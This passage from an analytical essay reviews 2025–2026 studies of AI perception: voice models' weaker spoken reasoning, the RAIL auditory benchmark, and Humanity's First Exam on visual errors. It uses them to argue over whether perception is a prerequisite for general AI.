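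Mishearing can't explain most of this gap. The recordings were clean, and the gap persisted even when the researchers removed acoustic problems. As a rough calculation, suppose a problem contains ten numbers or symbols that the system must hear correctly, and it gets each one right 98% of the time. It would get all ten right in about 82% of problems (0.98¹⁰). If GPT-5 made errors at that rate and failed whenever it missed one, its score would fall from 74.8% to about 61%, which is still ten times GPT-realtime's.

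Time pressure is a more plausible cause, although giving voice systems more time to think made almost no difference. A text model can work through a problem and correct mistakes before it answers, whereas a voice assistant has to begin speaking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. Systems that replied within about a second and a half all scored around 10%. Lin and colleagues also built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned that reasoning into speech. This system did better than the ordinary voice systems but fell well short of GPT-5 answering in text, partly because the spoken answers did not always match the reasoning behind them.

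The remaining possibility is that the voice models were simply weaker at reasoning. GPT-realtime and GPT-5 are different models, and OpenAI designed GPT-realtime for quick conversation. Typing the same problems to GPT-realtime would help show whether speech was responsible. If it still scored about 6%, speech would have nothing to do with the gap, and if it scored 70%, speech would be the main cause. The researchers decided against this test, arguing that a voice model is built for speed even when someone types to it. They acknowledge that their study therefore cannot isolate the effect of speech. The study shows that people who talked to AI systems in 2025 got much worse reasoning than people who typed, but it does not show that hearing a question makes a model reason worse.

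*RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested hearing more thoroughly. The benchmark applies Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities used in *A Definition of AGI*, to sound. The researchers tested 26 models that accept audio on 5,306 recordings in 32 tasks. For comparison, 24 people answered a sample of 640 questions, with two to five people answering each. The table shows four of the five abilities the benchmark covers.

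| Ability, tested through sound | Average of 26 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People's rank among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory processing | 44% | 62% | 1st |
| Reasoning | 49% | 83% | 18th |
| Memory | 55% | 86% | 13th |
| Knowledge | 56% | 79% | 7th |

Auditory processing means telling sounds apart, following a rhythm and locating where a sound comes from. No model matched people at it, although many beat them at reasoning about what they had heard. (The remaining ability, efficiency, depends on how many tokens a model uses to reason, which has no obvious human equivalent.)

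Models did best on sounds they could turn into words. The median model scored between 56% and 74% on tasks where knowledge of language helps, such as understanding distorted speech, but between 31% and 42% on tasks where it doesn't, such as naming a pitch or following a rhythm, and only 28% on locating a sound. Two of Google's models scored 100% on short-term memory for speech, but none of the 26 models exceeded 60% on memory for other sounds and tone of voice. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 45% on identifying a machine from its noise, against 33% for guessing. These models seem to use audio largely to obtain text, as a speech recogniser does.

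It is less clear whether models that hear better also reason better. Jin and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.53 between auditory processing and knowledge across the models. But every question in the benchmark is presented as audio, so poor hearing lowers a model's scores on all of them. Better auditory processing also did not always go with better reasoning. GPT-Audio had the lowest auditory processing score, 26%, but the eighth-highest reasoning score. Step Audio R1 scored lower than its smaller relative Step Audio 2 mini on auditory processing (41% against 52%) but much higher on reasoning (68% against 51%).

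The researchers also conclude that training in written reasoning transfers poorly to sound. Two models with such training did well on spoken quantitative problems, while two others built on similar language models did noticeably worse. This comparison is weak because the successful pair had more than 31 billion parameters each and the others fewer than 9 billion. A better-supported finding is that most of the openly available models scored below 50% on tasks that involve following rules through several steps. In one such task, the model must update a list after each noise it hears. A sniff means "reverse the list", a cough means "duplicate" and a cleared throat means "delete". A model might fail because it doesn't recognise the cough or because it loses track of the list, and telling which would require a written version of the task.

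### Difficult theorems and easy pictures

Google researchers have tested models on questions that, unlike mathematical research, people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions and gave each one six times to 18 recent models. In one question, the models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a group that have no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and at least three out of four people had solved the original question in every group.

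The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The researchers calculated that the same five would get 16 answers in a row right, four on each of the four variants, an average of 86% of the time. They traced 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

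The 73% figure comes from a single AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, which classified the mistakes, though a second model from another company put the share at 72%. Visual mistakes would have been common even if the models had been equally good at everything, because 58% of the exam's questions had an image. More importantly, the exam included only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on everyday pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) based its 2,876 questions on what ordinary people can reliably see, from reading text to tracking objects, and also found consistent weaknesses in models.

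Comparing the models with people makes the visual weakness clearer. On the first set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematics and procedures, at 76%. The models showed the reverse order on the final questions, with 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models.

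Extra reasoning did little to improve models' performance on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its rate of perfect results rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Longer reasoning may not recover details that a model failed to pick up from an image, whereas a person who is unsure how many mugs are steaming can look again.

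The best model's mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, so they look more like specific weaknesses than random errors. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 tries at a question right only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Allowing it four tries at a question helped hardly more than allowing one.

In the same autumn, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. This refutes the claim that a machine must perceive as reliably as a person before it can do research-level mathematics. It also counts against the weaker claim that perception only has to stay ahead of reasoning, because the models were already more reliable at mathematics than at counting mugs. In hearing, too, RAIL's models were worse than people at telling sounds apart, while several were better at reasoning.

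Someone who thinks perception is a prerequisite for general AI could still argue that a machine needs at least some of it. The results of 2026 can't refute this, because the strongest models take in images as well as text. Their vision is imperfect but far from bad, and it may be good enough to meet the requirement. Testing whether they needed vision at all would require repeating the blank-image experiment on a model of the largest size and comparing its mathematics with that of a model trained on real images. At 3 billion parameters, using blank images made no difference to general performance on text, which is some reason to expect that a text-only model could do mathematics just as well. But a full-scale test would cost as much as training a leading model again, and the resulting model would be a worse product.

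Even a successful text-only model would depend on human perception, because nearly all the people who wrote its training text could see and hear. BERT learned roughly how colours relate to one another because sighted people describe things like sunsets and strawberries. This may mean that somebody has to perceive the world before a machine can learn about it from text, but that the machine itself does not have to. AlphaZero did not rely on anyone's perception, since it learned chess from the rules alone, but it learned only board games. Nobody has yet trained a system with broad abilities without using what people have written, drawn or recorded.
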